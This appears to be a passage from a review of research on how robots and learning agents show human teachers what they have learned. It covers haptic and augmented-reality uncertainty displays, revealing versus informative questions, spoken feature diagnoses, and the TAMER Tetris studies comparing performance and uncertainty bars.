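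In *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration*, Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023) propose a more direct test of the effect of an explanation. They plan to divide non-experts into two groups and tell one how the robot learns from demonstrations. Participants would guide an arm to place an object at a target and to slide another down a chute, while the researchers record their movements, pupil size and mental workload. The paper, from the ESREL safety conference, contains only the experiment's design, with no results. The explanation would also cover how the robot learns in general, not what it had learned from the teacher so far.

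### Showing where the robot will reach

In the case study that concludes their review, Habibian and colleagues had twelve participants teach a robot arm to fit wooden legs into the base of a chair. Before the experiment, participants had up to 15 minutes to practise with the robot and its displays. The arm had already learned part of the task from a few expert examples. Whenever it went wrong, participants could stop it and guide it by hand to the correct position, and it retrained on the correction.

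To find out where the robot was unsure, the researchers trained several neural networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights. Each network predicted the next position for the arm. The robot used the average of these predictions and was considered confident if their standard deviation was below 0.45.

For a simplified case with four networks and a single joint, the calculation looks like this:

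| Proposed joint positions | Average | Standard deviation | Robot's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.07 | Confident |
| 0.3, 0.3, 1.7, 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | Unsure |

The robot would aim for the same position in both cases, but in the second row none of the networks proposed it. A teacher who saw only the planned position could not tell the two cases apart, so the displays also showed whether the robot was unsure.

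Each participant taught under three conditions. In one, the arm's movements were their only feedback. In another, a monitor showed a simulated arm with a coloured sphere at each position the robot had learned to reach, green if the robot was confident and red if it was not. In the third, an augmented-reality headset placed the spheres in the participant's view of the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed their wrist when the arm approached a position the robot was unsure about.

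Without a display, participants misjudged which chair leg the robot was reaching for in 35% of trials. In one case, the robot was reaching for the leftmost leg and the participant mistakenly guided it to the rightmost one. With either display, participants always taught the part of the task that the robot was attempting, and the robot learned to reach and place the legs more accurately. Errors were smallest with the headset.

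Participants found both displays easier to understand than the arm's movements alone. They gave the monitor the highest preference ratings because several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable. Others complained that the monitor drew their eyes away from the robot. Trust was significantly higher with the monitor than with no display, but the headset did not raise it significantly. The study did not test whether participants could tell when the robot had learned enough.

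### Reaching a teacher who looks away

The chair study used the headset and wristband together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) had tested them separately in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*. Ten people steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot worked out which of several known goals they wanted, such as placing a cup on the upper or lower shelf. The headset showed a path to each goal. Paths turned from grey to bright orange as the robot became more confident in them, and vanished when it ruled them out.

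The wristband called for help at what the researchers term critical states, where the robot's compromise between the likely goals would be much worse than the best action for each:

C(s) = Σ b(g) [Q(s, best action for g) − Q(s, robot's action)]

b(g) is the robot's belief in goal g, and the Q inside the sum is minus the squared distance to that goal after the action. Suppose two shelves are equally likely goals, with one two steps above the arm and the other two steps below. The robot's best compromise is to move straight ahead. When the shelves are ten steps ahead, C is about 0.4, so the robot can wait. When they are two steps ahead, C is about 1.7, because the robot must soon go up or down. Once C passes a threshold, the wristband squeezes the person's wrist and vibrates at the top and bottom to prompt a movement up or down.

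Participants also had to play a computer game on a screen at right angles to the robot, so they could not watch both at once. In a fourth condition, the game screen also showed the robot's beliefs and text alerts.

People spent no less time steering with the headset alone than with the on-screen messages or the wristband alone. Participants with the wristband scored higher in the game, because they could ignore the robot until it needed them. Using the headset and wristband together gave the shortest steering time and the highest teaching efficiency, defined as the robot's final belief in the correct goal divided by steering time. A picture of what the robot has learned helps only while the teacher is looking at it, and a squeeze on the wrist can bring their attention back. Mullen and colleagues think a monitor with a wristband might work about as well and spare people the headset, but they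 did not test this.

### Pressure under the teacher's hands

A person guiding a robot arm by hand is already touching it, so the robot can signal through touch. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) wrapped thin plastic pouches around the arm. The pouches inflate in parts of the task where the robot is unsure, with pressure rising from 1 psi at 0% uncertainty to 3 psi at 100%.

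In a test with a stationary pipe, ten people tried to pick the higher of two pressures. On average, they were right three times out of four when the pressures differed by about 11%, which corresponds to about 11 percentage points of uncertainty around the middle of the scale. They had no time limit, however, and in a follow-up test people spent an average of 25 seconds on each pair.

Another ten people taught a robot arm to tidy objects away. The robot had learned from expert demonstrations with either the beginning or the end cut out. Participants guided it through the whole task to find the part it was unsure about, then demonstrated only that part. They did this with each of three signals of the robot's uncertainty: the pouches around the arm, the same pouches lying on the table, and a percentage on a monitor.

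With the pouches on the arm, the second demonstration took less time and reduced the robot's uncertainty more than with either alternative. Participants were not significantly better at finding the right part of the task with the pouches than with the monitor. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), an earlier report of the experiment, suggests that the improvement came from better demonstrations. People using the monitor often stopped to check it, and the robot recorded these pauses as part of the demonstration.

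Even a signal that people can feel clearly must fit their expectations. Some participants assumed that a robot always knows how a task starts, and one asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?" This assumption may have led them to doubt a correct signal. The study also measured success by the drop in the robot's own uncertainty, but a robot can be confident and still perform badly. Chernova and Veloso's simulated car, for example, was confident while it was still hitting other vehicles.

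Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues also tried sending three signals at once. Twelve people guided a robot arm through a mock welding task while it signalled them to pay attention to its height, its angle or its distance from the edge of the table. In one version each signal had its own section of the arm, while in the other every section carried all three signals in neighbouring rings.

In a separate test on stationary pipes, people had identified widely spaced signals slightly more accurately than neighbouring ones (96% compared with 93%), though more slowly. On the moving arm, the neighbouring signals worked better because people did not have to let go and feel for a signal elsewhere. People gave better demonstrations with them than with the spaced signals, and took less time than with the monitor to give demonstrations that were about as good. Eight people liked the neighbouring signals best,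 four preferred the monitor, and nobody chose the spaced signals. The researchers randomised when the robot asked for each kind of help, so the study shows how well people follow such signals but does not test how well they understand what a robot has learned.

The best arrangement may also differ between people. *A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer* (2025) describes a haptic display whose air circuits users can reconnect to change the signals. In tests on two tasks, people performed better with signals chosen to suit them than with the alternatives.

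### The price of not pausing

Signals given during a demonstration can lead the teacher to adjust it before it is finished. *ARMADA* (2024) describes an augmented-reality system in which people demonstrate a task with their own hands while a virtual robot copies them. A real robot could successfully replay significantly more of these demonstrations than of those recorded without the virtual robot. Showing people the virtual robot only before they demonstrated was less effective. The display shows whether the robot can physically make a movement, but not what it has learned.

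By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that practice with guides beforehand worked much better than live warnings. But the guides and warnings gave different advice, so the comparison cannot show whether the same advice works better before or during a demonstration.

Live signals save time but cover only the situations the teacher demonstrates. If a robot would put one object in ten in the wrong bin, its predictions for ten randomly chosen objects would reveal at least one mistake about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it would misplace one in a hundred, the chance falls to about 10%. A teacher who keeps picking similar objects may find out even less. Fixed trials like Sena and Howard's take extra time, but they test the robot in places the teacher might have ignored.

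If the robot shows its predicted action or marks a position, the teacher can spot a mistake even when the robot is confident. Pressure or vibration that shows only uncertainty cannot reveal such a mistake, because the teacher feels nothing when the robot is confidently wrong. But the teacher can feel pressure without looking up, and a detailed picture takes more effort to read.

Any signal also takes effort for the designer to build and for the teacher to interpret. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* summarises work by the group behind the haptic displays, including a mathematical analysis of when communication is worthwhile. Communication is not worthwhile when it could hardly improve performance or when people struggle to understand the signal. The eight people who misread the PR2's gaze are an example of the second case. A robot that chooses its own questions can direct attention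 to situations the teacher would not have thought to demonstrate, and can ask in a form that also shows what it has already learned.

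## Questions that reveal which preferences the robot has learned

The robot Simon chose the questions whose answers would rule out the most possibilities, and its teachers had to work out what those questions showed about its knowledge. A question chosen only for its answer can mislead teachers about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm learning to put away dishes. It has learned that it should stack the plates, but not how high above the table to carry them. To find out, it shows the teacher two motions and asks which is better. In one, the arm stays close to the table and stacks the plate. In the other, it stays high throughout, so the plate misses the stack. The answer would tell the robot a lot about height, but the teacher may conclude that it hasn't learned about stacking either.

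### What a teacher infers from a question

As in the coffee example, the robot holds a belief about the teacher's objective θ. Habibian and colleagues condense this belief into a short summary. For every objective that might be right, the robot works out the best motion and measures its features. The average of these features, μ, describes what the robot would do if it had to act now. Their standard deviation, σ, describes how unsure it is. Together they form z*, the robot's actual state of knowledge. For the dishes, z* might be:

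| | Distance from the stack | Carrying height |
|---|---|---|
| Average (μ) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0 | 0.3 |

This robot is certain about stacking and unsure about height. The teacher cannot see z*, but can guess at it from the questions. If both motions in a question stack the plate, the robot presumably knows about stacking. If they differ in height, it is presumably unsure about height. The model therefore assumes that people expect a question Q to resemble what the robot has learned:

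P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and standard deviation of the features across the motions in the question, and z is any state of knowledge the robot might have. The teacher combines the last k questions by Bayes' rule:

b_H(z) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁ | z) × … × P(Q_k | z)

P(z) is what the teacher thought beforehand, and b_H(z) is what they think after the questions. The model leaves out older questions, because earlier research suggests that people respond mainly to a partner's recent behaviour. It also treats the robot's knowledge as fixed over those k questions, which is only roughly true of a robot that is learning.

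A question's revealing score is b_H(z*), the probability that the teacher would assign to the robot's actual state of knowledge after seeing the question.

### Clear questions and useful questions

The score for an informative question measures how much the robot expects to learn from the answer q:

I(θ; q | Q) = H(θ) − expected H(θ | q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A robot that is torn between two equally likely objectives has one bit of entropy, and an answer that settled the matter would gain it one bit. The robot then asks the question with the highest weighted sum:

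I(θ; q | Q) + λ b_H(z*)

With λ = 0, the robot chooses questions based only on the answer, and with a very large λ, it chooses them based only on what the teacher sees.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the teacher wants plates carried low or high. Each unit of distance from the stack costs 1 point. Each unit of height costs 4 points if the teacher wants plates low and earns 4 points if they want them high. The best motion averages a height of 0.2 for the first objective and 0.8 for the second, because the arm has to come down at the end to stack the plate. These two motions give the averages and deviations in the table above. The robot could ask any of three questions:

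| The two motions | Match with z* | Information | Sum (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stack the plate and average 0.5 in height, but one rises early and the other late | 0.91 | 0 bits | 0.91 |
| One stays low and stacks the plate, the other stays at height 1 and misses the stack by 1 | 0.59 | 0.71 bits | 1.30 |
| One stays low, the other starts high and then comes down, and both stack the plate | 1.00 | 0.59 bits | 1.59 |

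The match is the exponential from the formula for P(Q | z), used here as a simple stand-in for the full revealing score.

The first question is clear to the teacher, who sees the plate reach the stack twice while the height changes. However, both motions score the same under either objective, so the robot learns nothing from the teacher's choice. The question's match is slightly below 1 because the formula compares average heights, which are equal here.

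The second question is the most useful to the robot. A teacher who wants plates low would choose the low motion about 99% of the time, and one who wants them high would choose the high motion about 90% of the time. But the motions also differ in whether they stack the plate, which wrongly suggests that the robot is unsure about stacking. The third question is slightly less informative but avoids this problem, and it has the highest sum.

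As the robot learns, it gains less information from its questions. Once it is 95% sure that the teacher wants plates low, the second question would gain it only 0.19 bits instead of 0.71. The revealing score does not shrink in this way, so it increasingly decides which question the robot asks. Habibian and colleagues prove that if the teacher's preferences stay fixed and the teacher always chooses the motion they prefer, the information term tends to zero and the robot ends up asking purely revealing questions. By then the robot's uncertainty is small, so the two motions in each question look much alike and preview what the robot would do on its own.

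### Whether people can read the questions

To test the model, the researchers showed 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk videos of a robot arm moving across a table. The arm was learning three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. In each of six rounds, participants watched the robot ask three questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well it understood each preference. The robot was unsure only about height in half the rounds, and about both height and distance from the ball in the other half.

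Participants correctly identified what the robot was unsure about in both cases (p < 0.001). However, the robot chose its questions only to be revealing, so the experiment does not show how well people interpret questions that must also collect information.

In a follow-up, another 50 people saw a robot that was unsure about height and the ball. One version varied both in the same question, while the other varied one per question. Participants' ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.66). The researchers acknowledge that this result may not hold with more preferences, since participants had only three to follow.

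They then simulated 100 teachers who each answered 20 questions, once with a robot arm and once with a self-driving car. Compared with a robot that asked at random, one that asked only informative questions showed its teachers no more about what it had learned, and one that asked only revealing questions learned no faster. With the combined method, the robot learned about as fast as with informative questions alone and made its learning about as clear as with revealing questions alone.

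The simulated teachers interpreted questions using the same model that the robot used to choose them, so these results show that one question can serve both purposes if the model is right. Even with λ at 0.5, the lowest value tested, the combined questions revealed more than purely informative ones. The teachers' memory mattered more than λ. Teachers who remembered only the latest question did not get better at judging what the robot knew, but remembering three was enough for them to improve. The researchers recommend starting with λ = 1 and k of at least 3.

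### When people judged the robot ready

In the first of two in-person studies, ten people taught a Fetch robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. They taught each task once with informative questions and once with combined ones, answering eight questions each time. They could also say "I don't know". Then they watched the motion the robot had learned.

Participants rated the learned motions about equally for the two methods (p = 0.233). They found the combined questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on particular parts of the task (p < 0.01 for each). Some participants were still unsure what to attend to, such as when one motion had the right height and the other stacked the dishes correctly. The researchers now suspect that a question can vary several preferences if it is meant to reveal what the robot has learned, but should vary only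 one if the robot needs a clear answer.

The second study tested whether clearer questions help teachers judge what the robot has learned. Ten new people used both methods in two tasks. In the sorting task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and whether to place it at the front or back. The researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, whatever the teacher answered. After twelve questions, participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference, from 1 (never learned it) to 7 (fully understood it).

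In the stacking task, the robot could learn everything. Participants could stop teaching and deploy the robot after any question, up to a limit of twelve. The researchers also tracked regret and counted the robot as ready once its regret fell below 0.2, which typically took two to four questions.

| | Informative questions | Combined questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for the cup, which the robot could not learn | Near the middle | Low |
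| Ratings for shelf and position, which it did learn | Near the middle | High |
| How interpretable the robot seemed | Lower | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Questions answered before deploying the robot | All 12, and nobody chose to deploy it | About 6 |
| Regret when teaching ended | Below 0.2 long before | Below 0.2 a few questions before |

One participant changed their mind several times about how to stack the dishes, so it was unclear when that robot was ready.

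When the robot asked informative questions, people kept teaching it after it had learned the task, until they reached the limit. When it asked combined questions, they gave only a few unnecessary answers after it was ready, then stopped. This is direct evidence that the form of a question can change when people stop, which Huang and colleagues' experiments with gaze could not show. It also suggests that a robot with nothing left to ask could reassure a sceptical teacher, such as Simon's, by continuing to ask questions for a while to show what it has learned.

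However, the stacking task could reveal only whether teachers stopped too late. The robot learned quickly, so they were far less likely to stop too early. In the sorting task, the robot had a permanent gap, but teachers could not choose when to stop. So neither task shows whether people would refuse to deploy a robot that still had something to learn. Ten participants are also too few to estimate how often people would stop at the wrong moment.

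A more basic limit is that the robot can reveal doubts only about the features on its list. The choice of cup was on the list, so the robot could keep varying the cups in its questions, and people noticed. Suppose instead that the teacher wants plates kept level and the robot has no feature for tilt. If the plates happen to stay level in every question, the teacher may wrongly think the robot has learned to keep them level. If the tilt varies by chance, the teacher may think the robot is asking about it, but no answer can teach the robot about tilt. In either case, the robot would grow more certain about its listed features, and its questions would come to look like those of a robot that has finished learning. The teacher's best protection is seeing whole motions, including things the robot does not measure.

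### Naming the doubt in words

When a robot asks its teacher about a pair of motions, it has to use the pair both to get an answer and to show what it has learned, and these purposes can conflict. Losey describes a similar conflict for robots that use their movements both to do a task and to show what they have learned. The robot can instead use words to tell the teacher what it has learned.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks its teacher for better demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If the teacher always holds a mug within a few degrees of upright but moves it past a laptop at distances from 10 to 50 centimetres, they probably attended to the tilt and not to the laptop. The robot compares how much each feature varies with how much it varies in simulated demonstrations that either did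 or did not take that feature into account. A language model also filters out features unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug, with the same four goals each time. Before asking for three demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, performed the best motion it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. The reward in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the robot's choices matched the teacher's goals.

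| Before asking, the robot | Average change in reward | Workload (lower is easier) | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Performed its learned motion | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The difference in reward was statistically significant but small, and the differences in workload and preference were not significant. Much of the gain came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. After naming the laptop, the robot could assume that the teacher was attending to it, so it gave the other features less weight. When the researchers turned this weighting off, the reward fell by 0.017, even though the robot still named the feature. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant.

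The words did change how people taught. Most participants who heard the feature said they had emphasised it, whereas those who watched the robot's motion often misidentified the problem. A single motion shows what the robot would do but not which part of it the robot is uncertain about. Still, some people liked having a concrete motion to correct, and one wanted to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

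The same researchers combined spoken doubts with questions about pairs of motions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) let the robot start from imperfect demonstrations and sort its features into three groups:

- For features the teacher demonstrated well, the robot keeps what it has learned.
- For features the teacher neglected, it discards its estimate and starts again.
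- For features that seem irrelevant, it assumes a weight near zero.

The robot is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are mostly about those. In simulations, the reward after five questions was on average 13% higher than with a standard method that kept the misleading estimates. The robot can also tell the teacher which feature to focus on when comparing the motions.

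Twelve people each tried the old and new starting beliefs, with and without the spoken explanation. In each of two tasks, they watched a simulated arm carry coffee and answered ten questions. The new starting belief and the explanation each improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001), and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. With the explanation, people found the questions easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported less workload. The explanation did not make them feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to know, and their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly.

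In simulations with one neglected feature, explained questions that focused on it helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the other features. One participant was also unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the teacher's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not yet tested this with people.

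In both user studies, the researchers ensured that the robot named the right feature. A real robot's diagnosis could be wrong, and a plain sentence naming the wrong feature might mislead the teacher more convincingly than an ambiguous motion. Large variation can also mean that the teacher doesn't care about the feature. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters, but they leave this to future work, along with letting teachers decide when to stop.

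### Asking the teacher to confirm an objective

A robot could also state what it has learned and ask whether that is correct. The most detailed evidence comes from software without a robot. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a model that learns people's preferences from their choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. The model describes each option along ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for dilemmas.

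In the experiments, 450 people made 20 choices each about dilemmas, and 449 people did the same for films. One of three groups only made choices. After every choice, the other two groups also saw three inferences the model had made about them, for example that they love emotional films. One of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-step scale. The researchers then compared predictions that used these responses with predictions from the choices alone.

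| What people could do | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove an inference | +4.5 percentage points | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change its strength | +2.3 percentage points | +2.6 percentage points |

In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their preferences that used their responses. This was true even in the film group that could only keep or remove inferences, where the responses did not improve predictions. So a teacher may agree with a robot's description of its objective even if it predicts their choices no better than a description they would reject.

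The description also has to match what the robot does. In the user study of *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), people told a system how a robot should move through rooms shown in five pictures. Language models turned their wishes into rules and numerical preferences and explained these in words. The participants judged the results, but the researchers tested the robot's behaviour separately, so the participants did not see a robot act on those preferences. Their judgements cannot show whether a teacher would have noticed a mismatch between the explanation and the robot's movements.

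The teacher can also use words to point out preferences that are missing from the robot's list. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the teacher watches the robot's best current motion and says what is wrong with it, for example, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it writes code for a new one, such as distance to the laptop. The model can also broaden the new feature to cover all electronics and remove features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a bowl. The robot learns from demonstrations how much each remaining feature matters.

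The tests scored the robot's behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In simple simulated worlds, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing one was too narrow. In simulations and in a study with human corrections and a real robot, the method with all three kinds of edit achieved consistently higher rewards than the alternatives. But this method depends on the teacher noticing the mistake in the robot's motion, because a robot cannot report uncertainty about something it does not measure.

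## A performance bar and an uncertainty bar in a Tetris training study

A robot's questions can show its teacher what it is still unsure about, but they give only a rough idea of how far training has come. A chart on a screen can show this directly. One study compared a chart of the learner's results with a chart of its uncertainty and found that each changed how people taught. The learner was a software agent that played Tetris, not a robot. Li, Hung and colleagues first described the study in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), and Li, Whiteson and colleagues analysed it further in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015).

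### Learning to predict approval

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall one at a time onto a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. A complete row disappears, and the game ends when the stack grows too high. The agent chose where each piece should land. The teacher, whom these studies call the trainer, pressed one key to approve of a placement (+1) and another to disapprove (−1). Repeated presses made the feedback stronger.

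The agent used TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008. A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval the trainer will give for placement a on board s, and always picks the placement with the highest prediction. In Tetris, the prediction is a weighted sum of 46 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes in the stack. When the trainer gives feedback r, the agent adjusts the weights to bring Ĥ(s, a) closer to r.

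Suppose there are only two features, rows cleared and holes created, with weights of 0.5 and 0. Placement A clears one row but creates two holes, and placement B does neither. The predictions are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the agent picks A. The trainer disapproves and presses the key twice, so r = −2 and the prediction was 2.5 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight changes by 0.1 × (−2.5) × the value of its feature:

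Weight for rows cleared: 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

Weight for holes: 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

New prediction for A: 0.25 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.75

Next time, the agent would choose B. The weight for clearing rows has also fallen, although the trainer didn't object to that. Later approval will have to restore the weight. Every press affects how the agent rates many other placements, so careless feedback on one board can worsen decisions on others.

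Sophie, the animated cook in Thomaz's game, added up the rewards she expected in the future. TAMER considers only the approval it expects for its next action, because a trainer who disapproves of a hole has already considered the trouble it will cause. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) point out that methods that look further ahead are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design. In the Tetris study, the agent learned nothing from silence and waited for the next press.

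### What the two bars measured

The performance display showed a bar for each game, and the bar's height showed how many lines the agent had cleared. The current game's bar was pink and those for earlier games were dark blue, so the trainer could compare the agent's latest results with its first ones.

The uncertainty display looked almost the same but had one bar for each piece. Its height showed how much the current board differed from boards on which the agent had already received feedback:

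U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar boards with feedback, starting with the closest. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the boards' features. For a simplified board described only by its tallest column and its number of holes, the calculation might look like this, with a current height of 8 and three holes:

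| Earlier board with feedback | Distance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height 8, 5 holes | 2 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Height 5, 7 holes | 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Height 14, 11 holes | 10 | 0.15 | 1.50 |

The uncertainty is 4.1. If the trainer now presses either the approval or the disapproval key, the current board joins the list at a distance of 0. The three distances become 0, 2 and 5, and the uncertainty falls to 1.35. The bar drops by two thirds even if the trainer's feedback was wrong.

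Chernova and Veloso's robot also measured its distance from familiar situations, but it used that distance to decide when to ask for a demonstration. The Tetris agent did not use its uncertainty when learning. Li and colleagues chose a simple measure that they expected to draw as much feedback as possible, and hoped that trainers would give that feedback where the agent needed it.

The measure may also have drawn attention to the wrong boards. Of the 46 features, 23 are the squares of the other 23. Adding a block to a column of 2 raises the square of its height by 5, while adding one to a column of 14 raises it by 29. Differences between tall stacks therefore count for more, and the bar can be high simply because the stack is tall.

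### Longer training and more feedback

Li and colleagues recruited 70 people from more than ten countries, aged 19 to 63. Some had a background in artificial intelligence, while at least eight could not program. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the performance bar, the uncertainty bar or no bar. Participants trained their agents online, as often as they liked over seven days, and could change the speed of the falling pieces. The researchers excluded 19 people who never started or accidentally trained more than one agent, which left 51.

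To measure learning, the researchers saved each agent's policy after every 200 pieces and had it play 20 games without a trainer. The table gives training time, pieces and key presses relative to the group without a bar.

| | No bar | Performance bar | Uncertainty bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Training time | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
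| Key presses | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

The effects on training time and key presses were statistically significant or borderline, with p-values from below 0.02 to 0.05. The tests were one-tailed, which halves the p-value compared with a test for a difference in either direction. The exact ratios are also uncertain, because the journal article has "2.2 times more" training time where the 2013 paper has "220% more", which literally means 3.2 times as much. On either reading, people trained longest with the performance bar and gave the most feedback with the uncertainty bar.

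The two bars also led to different styles of teaching. Judging by the number of key presses per piece, trainers with the performance bar seem to have given feedback about 0.3 times as often as those without a bar, and trainers with the uncertainty bar about 1.4 times as often.

The evidence on what the agents learned is much weaker. The abstract of the journal article states that performance increased with the performance bar, but neither group's final score differed significantly from the no-bar group's (p = 0.27 for the performance bar, p = 0.24 for the uncertainty bar). The results section acknowledges this and suggests that the sample may have been too small. For most of training, though, the performance group's average stayed above those of the other two groups, and the uncertainty group's stayed below them.

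The p-value for the performance bar implies that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 1,400 lines, which is more than the average score. A study would therefore need roughly 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 315 lines. An earlier Tetris experiment with TAMER suggests why scores vary so much. In *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), 23 of 79 agents cleared no more than one line per game late in training, 47 cleared more than 100, and only nine fell in between. A few trainers who fail completely can therefore change a group's average substantially.

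### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues explain their results with a saying from research on organisations, "you get what you measure". People who see a number try to improve it and pay less attention to other goals. Trainers who saw the number of lines cleared worked on clearing lines, while those who saw the agent's uncertainty pressed keys to lower it, even when they had no opinion about the placement.

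To test this, the researchers compared the boards on which trainers gave feedback. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many features into a few combined scales. The first scale mainly reflected the holes in the stack and its height. The second ran from stacks tall in the middle to stacks tall at the sides.

For the first 300 pieces, all three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, trainers with the uncertainty bar gave feedback on a much wider range of board shapes, including many stacks that were tall in the middle, while those with the performance bar concentrated on flatter ones. Within the uncertainty group, trainers who kept to a narrower range had better agents.

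This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it. Trainers who press the keys 3.9 times as often will cover more kinds of board even if they choose boards in the same way. The two scales also capture only about 54% of the variation between boards. And an agent that plays badly produces more odd-looking stacks, so poor play may partly cause the wider spread.

The researchers also simulated distracted trainers by taking the recorded feedback from the group without a bar and, wherever a trainer had stayed silent, adding a random approval or disapproval with probability ε. They then retrained the agents on the altered records, ten times for each trainer and each value of ε. At ε = 0.25, the average uncertainty and the final score came close to those of the real group with the uncertainty bar. After the first 400 pieces, ε = 0.5 matched that group's uncertainty better, which suggests that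 trainers became more distracted once their agents stopped improving.

The simulation shows that random presses could produce such a result, but not that people pressed at random. The drop in score that it reproduces may be due to chance. Honest feedback could also have lowered the score if it was about boards that a good player rarely reaches, because the agent has to fit all its feedback with the same 46 weights.

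Knox and colleagues had raised this possibility a year before the bar study, after testing an agent that deliberately played worse when its trainer's feedback became rare. Among successful trainers, the worse play appeared to increase feedback, although the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Across all trainers, however, agents that always chose their best-rated placement learned to play better than those that deliberately played worse (p = 0.015). Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves helps an agent tell mediocre placements from worse ones, but the agent needs to tell the best from the second best. Frustrated trainers may also have given poorer feedback.

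Among trainers with the uncertainty bar, those who rated themselves as more empathetic on a questionnaire tended to have agents that performed worse (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). They may have felt a stronger urge to relieve the agent's apparent uncertainty. But the result may be a coincidence, because Li and colleagues tested 24 correlations and only 38 people across the three groups filled in the questionnaire.

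### Leaderboards and a museum

The group's next study added competition. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, had 85 people train Tetris agents through Facebook. One group saw no performance information, and a second saw the performance bar. A third saw the bar and a leaderboard that ranked their agents against those of friends and other users. A fourth saw both and also received notifications about their agents' rank while they were away from the app.

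Trainers with a leaderboard trained longer, gave more feedback and ended up with better agents. Adding notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, so a few very persistent trainers probably account for the rise. Notifications did not improve the agents further. The more often people moved their mouse over the leaderboard, the better their agents tended to be (r = 0.72 without notifications and 0.67 with them), although people whose agents are doing well may also enjoy checking their rank.

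A later article on the same experiment, *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), concludes instead that the notifications improved learning and kept people training agents towards a higher result under a different scoring method. The leaderboard had shown a score as well as performance, and some trainers may have tried to maximise that score instead of the number of lines cleared. If so, whether the extra training helped depends on whether the researchers measure the score or the lines.

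The largest study took place at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, had 561 visitors, including 352 children, train an agent to play a version of *Super Mario Bros.* Everyone saw the performance bar, so the study could not show whether having the bar worked better than having none. Some visitors also saw rankings of the agents that family or friends were training beside them.

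Visitors who saw the ranking gave slightly more feedback (p = 0.05, effect size r = 0.10). Their agents scored higher, but the difference was tiny and not significant (p = 0.30, r = 0.04). A ranking among relatives is a different display from a bar, but this result is a reason not to assume that a larger sample would have produced a clear difference in the Tetris scores.

None of these follow-up studies used a physical robot. Knox, Stone and Breazeal planned a demonstration in which conference visitors would use TAMER and related methods to teach a simulated robot to navigate, but it did not repeat the comparison of the two bars. On a real robot, extra training would take longer and the robot could break things, whereas a Tetris trainer can speed up the game and loses nothing when the agent fails.

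### When a bar keeps people teaching

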